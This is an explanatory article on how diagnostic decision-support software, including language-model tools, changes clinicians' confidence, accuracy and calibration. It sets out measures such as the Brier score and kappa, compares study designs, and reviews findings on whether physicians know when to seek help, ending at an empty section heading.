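# How diagnostic decision support changes clinicians' confidence and calibration

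## Background: suggestions, confidence and the decisions that depend on them

Diagnostic decision support is software that takes information about a patient and proposes one or more diagnoses for a clinician to consider. The first such programs date from the 1970s. Their successors include programs that list possible diseases, classifiers that read medical images, and large language models that work from the clinician's own notes. The clinician still makes the diagnosis, but a suggestion can change both which diagnosis they make and how sure they feel about it. A clinician may become surer without being right more often. Calibration is the match between how sure clinicians are and how often they are right.

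*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, an analysis of data from a randomised study, gives the example of a 50-year-old man who comes to an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain. Most physicians will think first of acute coronary syndrome, in which the heart muscle suddenly loses some of its blood supply. The pain could also come from an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) or a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lungs). A ranked list of such candidates is called a differential diagnosis. A physician who has all three in mind from the start can change course quickly if the heart turns out to be fine. The distinction matters because the clot-preventing drugs that help with a blocked coronary artery can do grave harm when the aorta has torn.

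### What the clinician sees

The oldest form of diagnostic decision support is the differential-diagnosis generator. The clinician enters the patient's characteristics, symptoms and findings, and the program uses probability calculations or text mining to match them against a large database of diseases and return a list. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the protocol of a trial in emergency departments, explains that such programs are built because misdiagnosis is most common when the right diagnosis was never considered, and no emergency physician can think of everything. In Isabel, a commercial example, a clinician can enter a few symptoms and a recent journey, as in the screenshot on PCOM Library's *Isabel* page, and see a list of possible causes. According to the vendor's product page, EBSCO's *Isabel*, the program can also draw on the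 health record directly, and it flags diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. For the man with chest pain, the physician might see a checklist that includes all three candidate diagnoses, with the dissection flagged.

A ranked list of possible diagnoses rarely conflicts outright with the physician's own diagnosis. If the physician favours acute coronary syndrome and it is third on the list, it is hard to say whether that counts as agreement.

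Image classifiers usually have a narrower task. In its 2026 guidance on decision-support software, the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes programs of this type as picking out abnormal structures in a scan, or determining the size, shape and location of a suspected nodule. The clinician sees marks on the image or a proposed label. If the man has a chest scan, a classifier might outline a suspected tear in the aorta, and the physician either sees a tear there too or doesn't. It is therefore easier to tell whether the physician and the program agree than it is with a list.

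Language models can present diagnostic suggestions in prose. A well-documented example is AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health built into the electronic records of its clinics in Nairobi. In the version that *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes, the clinician pressed a button and chose one of four prompts. The fullest response was several paragraphs long and covered the differential diagnosis, further tests, gaps in the history and examination, and treatment under the guidelines. The effect of the suggested diagnosis itself is harder to isolate in this format, because a physician who reads that a patient may have a dissection also reads the reasons for suspecting it and which scan to order.

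### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence is the clinician's own estimate of how likely their diagnosis is to be right. Accuracy is the share of diagnoses that are right. If a physician says she is 80% sure that a patient has acute coronary syndrome, his case alone can't show whether 80% was the right figure, because he either has the condition or he doesn't. Researchers have to look at all the cases in which she says 80%. If she is right in about 80% of them, her confidence is calibrated. If she is right in only 60%, she is overconfident, and if she is right in 95%, she is underconfident. There are several formulas for measuring the size of the mismatch, all based on this comparison.

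Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* and found that clinicians' confidence often does not follow their accuracy. They attribute this to the two having partly different causes. Accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a clinician gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the amount of information. In one of the studies, clinicians grew more confident when they received extra facts about the patient that had no diagnostic value. A program's suggestion is also extra information, so it could plausibly raise confidence whether or not it improves the diagnosis.

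Practice does not reliably correct the mismatch, because clinicians get inconsistent feedback on their diagnoses. The emergency physician who sends the man to a cardiology ward may never learn his final diagnosis. Aiyer and colleagues point out that clinicians who receive no feedback can carry on as if it had been positive.

### Deciding whether to consult a tool

A suggestion can have an effect only if someone looks at it. With pull support, the clinician has to open the program, enter the case and press a button to get a suggestion, whereas push support shows it automatically.

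Pull support, which physicians must choose to consult, depends heavily on their calibration. A physician who is 95% sure of acute coronary syndrome has little reason to open a differential-diagnosis generator. If her patient actually has an aortic dissection, she misses the list when it could have helped most. An underconfident physician loses time consulting the program about many patients he has already diagnosed correctly. Developers usually expect physicians to notice when they need advice, according to *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, but its abstract cites the poor use of such systems as a reason to doubt this.

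Penda Health has tried much the same tool in two forms, one that clinicians open with a button and a rebuilt one that runs in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda Health and OpenAI staff, reports that clinicians used the button version in only about 60% of visits. In the rebuilt version, the model reviews each key field in the record, such as the notes or the diagnosis, as soon as the clinician finishes it. The model then returns a colour. Green is a tick and needs no action. Red opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge before going on. Yellow shows a small ringing bell icon that the clinician may open or ignore, so it combines the two forms, with an automatic alert and advice that the clinician has to open.

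Push support means the clinician no longer has to make the first decision, but it creates other problems. When the threshold for an alert is too low, as Korom and colleagues saw in testing, warnings multiply and clinicians may start to ignore them. Timing was also difficult. The team first considered running the model when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

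### Deciding whether to accept or override

A clinician can accept the tool's suggested diagnosis or override it and keep their own. To choose well, they need to estimate both their own chance of being right and the tool's. Even if they judge the tool correctly, overconfident clinicians will override it too often and underconfident clinicians will accept its suggestions too often.

In real consultations, much advice comes in parts, so clinicians can follow only some of it. In a randomised trial of the push version of AI Consult, experts reviewed 1,000 encounters with a red alert and found that clinicians had partly followed the advice in 57% of them (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

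The best-known way for this decision to go wrong is automation bias, which *Automation bias*, a systematic review (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), defines broadly as the tendency to over-rely on automation. The FDA's guidance distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. According to the guidance, urgency makes the bias worse because the clinician has too little time to weigh other information. For a suggested diagnosis, it is more useful to define automation bias narrowly, as following a tool's output when the clinician's own judgment or the available evidence should have led them to reject it.

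Following a wrong suggestion is this kind of automation bias only if the clinician has evidence against it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. Suppose her patient is the 50-year-old man, and the system suggests acute coronary syndrome when he has a torn aorta. If his blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other, a classic warning sign of dissection, and she follows the suggestion anyway, that is automation bias. If every finding she has fits a coronary problem, she has made a reasonable decision that happened to be wrong. The rate at which clinicians follow wrong suggestions is therefore an upper limit on the rate of this kind of automation bias, which may be much lower.

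### Deciding what to do next for the patient

A clinician's confidence in a diagnosis helps determine whether they order another test, refer the patient, start treatment or stop looking for other explanations. For example, a physician who is 95% sure that a patient has acute coronary syndrome will probably treat him for it, but if she is only 60% sure, she may want a scan of the aorta first.

The studies that Aiyer and colleagues collected partly support this. Hospital physicians in the United States who felt less confident ordered more tests. Unnecessary medication was associated with underconfidence in one study and with overconfidence in another. Higher confidence was associated with more referrals to specialists, which would be surprising if doubt were the main reason for referring. So confidence affects care, but a rise in confidence won't necessarily push every later decision in the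 same direction.

### When more confidence is an improvement

Developers and researchers sometimes treat greater confidence as a benefit in itself. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on middle-ear disease, notes that a confident physician can strengthen a patient's trust and willingness to follow treatment, but that too much confidence can keep physicians from recognising their own mistakes.

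Suppose a physician diagnoses 100 patients with chest pain, gets 60 right, and is 60% confident on average. A tool that raises her to 80 correct diagnoses and 80% confidence helps her patients, and her added confidence is justified. If the tool raises her confidence to 80% but she still gets only 60 right, it makes things worse, even though she may like it just as much. She will see less reason to order a scan that would catch an aortic dissection, or to listen to a colleague who doubts her diagnosis.

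A gain in confidence can still be welcome when accuracy doesn't rise. If she had been right about 80 patients all along but felt only 60% sure, a tool that merely reassured her would have brought her confidence into line with her ability, and perhaps spared some patients a needless test. A fall in confidence can also be an improvement if she was too sure to begin with. In either case, her accuracy should support her final confidence. Aiyer and colleagues conclude that interventions should aim for calibrated confidence, since raising confidence without regard to accuracy may make overconfidence worse.

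### How a vignette experiment works

To find out which of these things a tool does, researchers need to know the right diagnosis, and with real patients they often don't. They therefore often use vignettes, which are written patient cases with a known correct answer. Of the 77 studies in the review by Aiyer and colleagues, 44 used them.

In the simplest design for testing a tool, a clinician reads the case, gives an initial diagnosis and rates their confidence in it, often on a scale of 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. After seeing the tool's suggestion, the clinician gives a final diagnosis and rates their confidence again. The researchers decide what the suggestion contains, so they can make it right in some cases and wrong in others. They don't need working software, and the middle-ear experiment used an AI that did not exist. If the chest-pain vignette describes a dissection and the planted suggestion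 is acute coronary syndrome, a physician who moves from "dissection, 60%" to "acute coronary syndrome, 80%" has abandoned the right diagnosis and become more confident, and an ordinary clinic would have no record of either change.

Studies differ in when physicians see the suggestion. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* had 297 general practitioners diagnose nine cases each. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before gathering further information, another committed to a diagnosis first and then saw which alternatives remained open, and a control group had no support. Only the early list improved accuracy over the control group. But when the list comes first, there is no initial diagnosis free of the tool's influence, so researchers have to compare different physicians instead of the same physician before and after. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical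 reasoning* compared an aided group with a control group among 248 physicians, most of them qualified family doctors. The physicians rated their certainty when they first named a diagnosis, again after they had asked for more findings, and a third time for their final answer. Such early ratings are unusual, and only five of the studies in the review by Aiyer and colleagues recorded confidence at any point before the final diagnosis.

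Vignettes are quick, so each clinician can work through several, and researchers can average confidence and accuracy over the set. They are also artificial, because nobody is in pain, the relevant facts are on the page or a click away, and a wrong answer harms no one. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on a paper version, so the levels of confidence in these experiments may not carry over to a ward. A difference between two groups that read the same cases probably carries over better, although time pressure and interruptions could change it too.

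## How confidence and calibration are measured

The same physician can appear well calibrated or overconfident depending on how researchers ask her how sure she is and whether they score one diagnosis or a whole list.

### How clinicians state their confidence

Most studies measure confidence on a numerical scale, often a short one. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) showed eleven radiologists brain scans made without contrast dye and asked whether any part of the tumour would light up once the patient received the dye. The radiologists rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, averaging 6.88 when they worked alone and 7.23 when they could see a model's prediction. They felt surer with the model, but the ratings alone can't show whether they were too sure, because a 7 might mean "right about 70% of the time"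 or just "fairly sure". Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that a rating of 4 means little outside its own experiment, whereas researchers can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often the person is right.

A short rating scale can reveal a large mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, a researcher named Meyer describes physicians who got only about 5% of the hardest cases right but rated their confidence at about six out of ten. That rating is too high for 5% accuracy on any sensible reading of the scale. If their accuracy had been 55%, it would be rash to call them overconfident based on the same rating.

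Confidence percentages can be compared with accuracy if clinicians treat them as probabilities of being correct, which they may not. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, clinicians gave a confidence score from 0% to 100% based on image quality and how visible the key landmarks were. A clinician could score a sharp image at 95% and still misread it.

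The lowest sensible confidence rating also depends on the question. When there are only two possible answers, a pure guess is right half the time, so confidence in the chosen answer shouldn't fall below 50%. When a physician has to name the disease herself, 20% can be a sensible rating. Some imaging experiments ask for the probability that a finding is present, which researchers then have to convert into confidence in an answer. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) does this for 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. If a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at *b*, the paper takes her confidence to be *b* or 1 − *b*, whichever is larger. A radiologist who sees a 10% chance of a collapsed lung has in effect answered "no" with 90% confidence.

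A single percentage for the leading diagnosis doesn't show how likely the physician thinks the alternatives are. She could assign probabilities to several diagnoses, giving the man with chest pain a 70% chance of acute coronary syndrome, 15% of pulmonary embolism, 5% of aortic dissection and 10% of something else. If a suggestion leads her to raise dissection from 5% to 20%, she may order a scan even though her leading diagnosis hasn't changed. A question about the leading diagnosis alone would show only a small loss of confidence.

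The drawback of asking physicians for probabilities is that they find them hard to estimate. A course text from UCSF cites a survey in which physicians read the history, examination and ECG of a 58-year-old woman with chest pain and estimated the probability of several diagnoses. In surveys like this one, physicians give widely different estimates for the same patient. According to the text, asking for a clinical decision instead may produce more consistent answers.

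Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005), in *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?*, measured confidence by asking participants how likely they would be to seek help in reaching a diagnosis. This is close to the decision that matters for pull support, since a physician who wouldn't ask for help wouldn't open the program either. But willingness to seek help also depends on the stakes. A physician who is 90% sure that a patient has a harmless muscle strain may ask nobody, yet still want a second opinion when she is 90% sure of a coronary problem. Researchers can therefore use her answers to see whether she would seek help in the cases she gets wrong, but the answers don't give a percentage to compare with her accuracy.

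### What counts as a right diagnosis

When physicians may list several diagnoses, researchers can count an answer as right only when the true disease comes first, or whenever it appears anywhere on the list. Aiyer and colleagues note that the second rule favours physicians who write longer lists. The meaning of a confidence rating also varies, because some researchers ask physicians to rate their confidence in each diagnosis and others ask for one rating of the whole list.

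Apparent calibration can depend heavily on whether only the first diagnosis counts or any of the top three. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, physicians put the right diagnosis first in 32% of 132 case readings and among their top three in 42%. They estimated their chance of being right at 61% on average when the top three included the right diagnosis and 55% when it didn't, or about 57% overall. They were therefore overconfident by roughly 26 points if only the first diagnosis counts and 16 if all three do. If a physician's estimate referred only to her first diagnosis, the top-three rule would make her look better calibrated than she was.

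Lists of diagnoses create another problem when physicians use a tool, because a physician can add its suggestion without believing it. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* reports that dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right in 27% of cases without the tool and 36% with it. When the researchers compared three unaided diagnoses with four aided ones, accuracy rose from 37% to 60%. If the dermatologists' confidence had stayed the same, their overconfidence would have fallen by 9 percentage points on the first measure and 23 on the second.

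Lists of possible diagnoses can become more accurate without becoming longer. In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, the share of lists that missed the right diagnosis fell from 28% to 15%, even though clinicians whose final lists included the right diagnosis named fewer conditions than before. Reporting list length alongside accuracy lets readers see whether a gain in accuracy came with longer lists.

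### The gap, resolution and the Brier score

The simplest measure of calibration is the calibration gap:

Calibration gap = mean confidence − percentage of diagnoses that are right

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The gap describes the general level of confidence. It doesn't show whether a physician is surer of her right diagnoses than of her wrong ones, which is what resolution measures:

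Resolution = mean confidence in right diagnoses − mean confidence in wrong diagnoses

A physician with high resolution is more likely to be wrong when she feels unsure than when she feels confident, so she can save extra tests and second opinions for the patients she is unsure about.

The Brier score combines both aspects in one number. For each diagnosis, researchers write the confidence as a fraction *f*, set *c* to 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong, and square the difference. The score is the average over all *N* diagnoses:

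Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *c*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A physician scores 0 if she is always fully certain and always right, and 0.25 if she always reports 50% confidence, regardless of how often she is right.

Suppose a group of physicians makes 100 diagnoses from vignettes. Before they see a tool's suggestions, they get 60 right, with 70% confidence in each, and 40 wrong, with 50% in each. Afterwards they get 70 right, with 85% confidence in each, and 30 wrong, with 75% in each.

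| Measure | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Mean confidence | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62% | 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 75 = 82% |
| Calibration gap | 62 − 60 = +2 points | 82 − 70 = +12 points |
| Resolution | 70 − 50 = 20 points | 85 − 75 = 10 points |
| Brier score | 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.154 | 0.7 × 0.0225 + 0.3 × 0.5625 ≈ 0.185 |

The physicians made ten more correct diagnoses, but all three measures of their confidence got worse. Wrong diagnoses account for most of the decline. There are fewer of them than before, but the physicians are now 75% confident in each one, and because the Brier score squares the error, each adds 25 times as much to the score as a correct diagnosis held with 85% confidence. For any of the 30 misdiagnosed patients, the tool may have removed the doubt that would have led to another test.

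### The calibration curve

Before they used the tool, the physicians in the example were 30 points underconfident in their right diagnoses and 50 points overconfident in their wrong ones. The two errors nearly cancelled out, so the gap of +2 makes the physicians look almost perfectly calibrated.

A calibration curve shows this kind of cancellation. Researchers group the diagnoses by stated confidence, for example 50–60% and 60–70%, and plot each group's mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the percentage right on the vertical axis. If confidence is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the curve before the tool has two points, one at 50% confidence and 0% right and the other at 70% confidence and 100% right, both far from the diagonal. Real data are rarely this extreme, because most groups contain both right and wrong diagnoses.

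To reduce the curve to one number, researchers can take the squared distance of each point from the diagonal and weight it by the number of diagnoses in the group. If group *j* has *n* diagnoses, mean confidence *f* and a share *a* right, the formula is:

*C* = (1/*N*) × Σ *nⱼ*(*fⱼ* − *aⱼ*)²

Fleming and Lau explain how this quantity fits into the Brier score, which splits into three parts:

Brier score = *O* + *C* − *R*

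*O* is accuracy multiplied by one minus accuracy. *R* is a weighted average of the squared differences between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy. Writers on probability judgement call *R* "resolution", but it is not the difference in mean confidence defined above. The split is useful because *O* depends only on how often the physicians are right. In the example, *O* falls from 0.24 to 0.21, so a Brier score can change just because the diagnoses became more accurate. Assessing calibration therefore requires looking at *C* as well.

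Whether calibration appears to improve or worsen can depend on the formula. Expected calibration error, a common alternative to *C*, uses absolute distances from the diagonal instead of squared ones. In the example, it improves from 38 points to 33, while *C* worsens from 0.154 to about 0.185. The physicians moved closer to certainty on the diagnoses they got right, and without squaring, that improvement outweighs the increased error on the rest.

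Martin shows that the choice of calibration measure can affect conclusions drawn from real data. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose mean confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from AI assistance (p = 0.026). When Martin instead used an expected calibration error computed over ten groups, the association pointed the same way but was no longer significant (p = 0.24). The second measure also compared different quantities, the stated probability of a finding and how often the finding was present. Martin's main measure ignores the sign of each radiologist's gap between confidence and accuracy. Otherwise, a radiologist who is 20 points overconfident and another who is 20 points underconfident would have an average gap of zero, though neither is calibrated.

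### Kappa

Some researchers sort diagnoses into categories instead of averaging confidence. They divide them into confident and unconfident, and into right and wrong, and count how often the two divisions match. A confident right diagnosis is a match, and so is an unconfident wrong one. Some matches would occur by chance, so they use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

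Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It suits questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a physician would seek help. With a percentage scale, however, the cutoff researchers choose for "confident" can determine whether a tool appears to improve or worsen calibration. If the cutoff is 60% in the 100-diagnosis example, kappa is 1 before physicians use the tool, because they are confident in exactly the diagnoses they get right. Afterward they are confident in every diagnosis, and kappa drops to 0. If the cutoff is 80%, kappa rises from 0 to 1.

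Studies of diagnostic tools also use kappa to measure agreement between clinicians. In the brain-tumour study by Ruffle and colleagues, kappa between pairs of radiologists rose from 0.333 to 0.486 when they had the model's help. They gave the same answer more often, but this kind of kappa doesn't measure how sure they were or whether they were right, since two radiologists who follow the same wrong prediction also count as agreeing.

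### Metacognitive sensitivity

Psychologists use the term metacognitive sensitivity for a person's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Resolution is a simple measure of it, and the area under the type 2 ROC curve is a more elaborate one. The type 2 curve shows how well confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones, just as an ordinary ROC curve shows how well a test separates sick patients from healthy ones.

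Researchers choose a cut-off on the confidence scale and calculate the share of right diagnoses and the share of wrong ones rated above it. They repeat this for every possible cut-off, plot each pair of shares and measure the area under the resulting curve. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about whether a diagnosis is right, and 1 if every right diagnosis is rated above every wrong one.

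Only the order of the ratings matters, so the method works on a 1–10 scale as well as on percentages. For the same reason, it cannot detect general overconfidence. In the 100-diagnosis example, the area is 1 both before and after the tool because the physicians are always surer of their right diagnoses than of their wrong ones, even though the difference has halved. Researchers who want to know whether physicians are right 80% of the time when they report 80% confidence also need the gap or the curve.

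Many studies calculate a correlation between confidence and accuracy. Aiyer and colleagues found this method used about as often as the calibration gap. According to Fleming and Lau, correlations mix up sensitivity with a general tendency to give high or low ratings. If a physician rates her confidence as 3 out of 10 on every case, the correlation cannot be calculated, even if she privately feels surer about some cases than others.

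Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large existing datasets and found that resolution, the type 2 area and the other uncorrected measures rise substantially when the task gets easier. This matters for diagnostic tools because a helpful suggestion makes a case easier, so resolution may improve without the physician having become better at judging when she is right. Psychologists have developed corrections that compare a person's sensitivity with the level expected from their accuracy. The best known is the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′*, where *d′* measures how well a person tells two possibilities apart and meta-*d′* expresses the information in their confidence ratings in the same units. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decisions is lost by the time the person rates their confidence.

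Such corrections are hard to apply to written cases. Most of the measures apply only to tasks with two possible answers, and Rahnev recommends at least 100 answers per person. When he split people's answers in half and compared the two scores, the correlation averaged 0.86 with 100 answers but only 0.42 with 50. Researchers have to pool physicians when each one sees only nine cases, as in the early-suggestions experiment, and pooling can mislead. If more knowledgeable physicians are also more confident, confidence will track accuracy across the group even if no individual can tell her correct diagnoses from her wrong ones.

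### Before and after, separate arms, and a second look

A before-and-after design compares each physician with herself, so differences in skill between physicians can't distort the result, and researchers can see who changed their mind. But the physician also gets a second look at the case, and that alone may make her surer. Confidence depends partly on factors that don't directly track accuracy. Aiyer and colleagues include among these the time people spend deliberating and the total amount of evidence they consider, regardless of its quality. On rereading the chest-pain case, a physician might notice the difference in blood pressure between the arms and correct her diagnosis, or she might find nothing new and feel surer because the case is now familiar.

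In the brain-tumour study, each radiologist read 100 scans without the model, then read the same scans again within a week with its prediction displayed. Ruffle and colleagues chose this order because a radiologist who had already seen a prediction might remember it during the unaided reading. But every aided reading was therefore also a second reading, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from familiarity with the scans, as may some of the drop in reading time from about 46 seconds per case to 31.

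A control group that rereads the cases without the tool can separate the tool's effect from the effect of rereading. In the 100-diagnosis example, mean confidence rose by 20 points, from 62% to 82%. If the control group's mean confidence rose from 62% to 70%, the tool would account for 12 of the 20 points. Researchers should make the same subtraction for accuracy, because rereading can also correct mistakes. Some experiments, including a 2026 study of mammograms, have no such control group.

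Another solution is to vary the order. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 images twice, once with AI and once without, and either reading was equally likely to come first. Familiarity with the images then helps both conditions equally. However, a radiologist who starts with the AI's report may recall it during her unaided reading, which is the problem Ruffle and colleagues wanted to avoid. A long interval between readings makes this less likely, but the study did not use a fixed interval.

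Researchers can avoid having physicians reread cases by using separate arms. They can randomly assign some physicians to the tool and others to a control group, or give each physician the tool for some cases and not for others. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used data from 107 radiologists who each read 60 chest X-ray cases in four sets of 15. The sets came with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history, in random order. No radiologist saw a case twice, so familiarity can't explain a difference between the sets. The design can show that confidence was higher with AI, but not which diagnoses the AI changed, because researchers can't see what a radiologist would have said about an aided case without AI. It also needs more readings, because some of the difference between two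 sets of cases is due to chance.

The before-and-after design with a second-look control is the most informative of these for studying overriding, because it records the diagnosis that the physician kept or gave up. However, a physician who has committed to an initial diagnosis may be reluctant to abandon it. If physicians consult a tool earlier in practice than in the experiment, it could therefore have a larger effect in practice.

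### Right and wrong suggestions

An average over all cases can hide how a tool affects physicians when it is wrong. Suppose physicians start with 60% accuracy and 60% confidence, and a tool gives them 80 right suggestions and 20 wrong ones. After the right suggestions, they reach 80% accuracy and 75% confidence. After the wrong ones, their accuracy falls to 30%, but their confidence rises to 70%. Over all 100 cases, they are 70% accurate and 74% confident, so they seem only 4 points overconfident. But they are 40 points overconfident in the 20 cases where the tool was wrong, which the average partly offsets with 5 points of underconfidence in the other 80.

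The average also depends on how many wrong suggestions the researchers planted. If half the suggestions had been wrong, the same reactions would have produced a gap of 17.5 points. An overall figure from a vignette experiment therefore applies to a clinic only if the tool there is wrong about as often. Separate results for right and wrong suggestions are more useful, because readers can reweight them for a tool with a different error rate.

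Confidence can also be measured separately for correct and incorrect diagnoses. Ruffle and colleagues found that with the model's support, radiologists' mean confidence rose from 7.09 to 7.61 in their correct answers and fell from 6.39 to 6.12 in their incorrect ones. Both changes are desirable, but the overall rise of 0.35 points doesn't show that they went in opposite directions. However, the incorrect answers with and without support don't all come from the same cases. If the model corrected the errors that radiologists had been most confident about, mean confidence in the remaining errors would fall even if nobody became less confident in them. The comparison also doesn't show how radiologists reacted when the model was wrong.

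A change of diagnosis complicates the comparison further. A physician who goes from "dissection, 60%" to "acute coronary syndrome, 80%" appears to have gained 20 points of confidence, but the two ratings refer to different diseases. Her confidence in dissection must have dropped from 60% to 20% or less. To measure that drop, researchers have to ask her to rate the initial diagnosis again after she sees the suggestion, whether or not she still holds it.

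## Whether clinicians know when they need help

Pull support, which physicians must open themselves, works only if they feel less sure when they are wrong and that doubt leads them to open it. Friedman and colleagues tested both conditions at once by asking participants how likely they would be to seek help and using the answers as the measure of confidence.

### Students, residents and faculty

The team wrote detailed synopses of 36 difficult internal medicine cases and divided them into four sets of nine. They recruited 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty physicians. Each participant read one set, listed possible diagnoses for every case and rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to seek help. An answer counted as right if the true disease appeared anywhere on the list. The synopses often left out results that would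 have revealed the diagnosis, such as biopsies and scans, according to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005), a magazine report that quotes Friedman at length. Participants got only 40% of the cases right overall, with residents at 44% and faculty at 50%.

Friedman and colleagues called a case aligned if the participant was right and confident, or wrong and unsure. Residents were aligned in 63% of cases and faculty in 64%. Kappa, which measures agreement between confidence and correctness beyond chance, was 0.314 for all participants together, 0.349 for students, 0.227 for residents and 0.285 for faculty. So doubt was only weakly connected with error at every level of training, and the connection was not much stronger in faculty than in residents, despite the faculty's extra years of practice.

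Students wanted help when they were wrong, or didn't want it when they were right, in 78% of cases. Friedman's explanation was that the cases were too hard for them and they knew it. Someone who gets three-quarters of the cases wrong and always wants help will match on three-quarters of them, even if they can't tell which of their diagnoses are right. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and the students still scored slightly higher than the other groups.

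In the study, students were overconfident, meaning wrong but confident, in 25% of their misaligned cases, residents in 41% and faculty in 36%. These are shares of the misaligned cases, not of all cases. Residents were misaligned in 37% of cases, so they were wrong but confident in about 15% of all the cases they diagnosed (41% of 37%). In the rest of their misaligned cases, they were right but would have asked for help.

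The published percentages are enough to calculate how well doubt would have worked as a signal to consult a program. The students' accuracy, about 26%, follows from the overall figure because the three groups were the same size.

| Per 100 diagnoses (rounded) | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 26 | 44 | 50 |
| Wrong, but would not seek help | 6 | 15 | 13 |
| Right, but would seek help | 17 | 22 | 23 |
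| Would seek help, right or wrong | 85 | 63 | 60 |
| Share of wrong diagnoses that doubt flagged | 93% | 73% | 74% |
| Share of right diagnoses that doubt flagged | 63% | 50% | 46% |

Kappas recalculated from these numbers come within about 0.01 of the published ones, so the reconstruction should be close.

If the residents had opened a program whenever they felt like asking for help, they would have consulted it about 73% of their mistakes and in 63% of all cases. The same number of cases chosen at random would have included about 63% of their mistakes, so their sense of doubt improved on chance by about 10 percentage points. The improvement was about 14 points for faculty and about 8 for students.

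Cases in which clinicians would not have asked for help are more worrying. Residents felt no need for help in about 37 of every 100 cases, and they were wrong in 15 of those 37 (41%). Faculty were wrong in about a third of the cases in which they felt no need for help. A pull program, which gives advice only when asked, could not have corrected any of these errors.

An earlier report by the same team, from 2001, also used 36 cases and 216 participants, and also found underconfidence more common than overconfidence. Overconfident errors made up 17% of all cases in that report, whereas the 2005 percentages imply about 11%, presumably because the two analyses used different cutoffs between confident and unsure. The 2001 report also gave rank correlations between confidence and correctness, which don't require a cutoff. They were tiny, at 0.121 for students, 0.103 for faculty and 0.041 for residents,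 and the residents' figure was not statistically significant.

Some of the underconfidence may be justified. Suppose a resident correctly suspects a lymphoma, but the researchers have removed the biopsy result. She would be right to want help before acting, yet the study counts her as misaligned. This doesn't excuse the overconfident cases, because a resident who is wrong, lacks the decisive test result and still sees no need for help has misjudged her position.

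### Hard cases that don't feel hard

Friedman's cases were all difficult, so his results don't show whether physicians notice when a case is harder than usual. Meyer and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 118 general internists in the United States. Each diagnosed four vignettes, two easier and two harder. They received the history first, then the physical examination, general test results and finally the definitive test result. After each stage, they named up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive result, they also said what else they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral or reference materials.

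Clinicians in one study diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell much less, from 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases to 6.4 on the harder ones.

The physicians' requests bear more directly on pull support, which clinicians have to ask for. Those who felt more confident requested fewer additional tests, so confidence did influence what they did. But Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval* points out that they didn't ask for more second opinions or referrals on the harder cases. CRICO similarly reports that they generally didn't seek more tests or consultations for the cases they were getting almost entirely wrong.

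The physicians did ask for more reference materials on the harder cases, the one exception and a point in favour of pull support. Of the resources on offer, reference materials are the most like a program that lists possible diagnoses, since a physician can use them alone and without owing a colleague a favour. Perhaps some of the internists who wouldn't have phoned a specialist would have opened such a program. The experiment didn't offer them one, and it can't show whether those who asked for reference materials were the ones who most needed them.

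### Choosing which diagnoses to revisit

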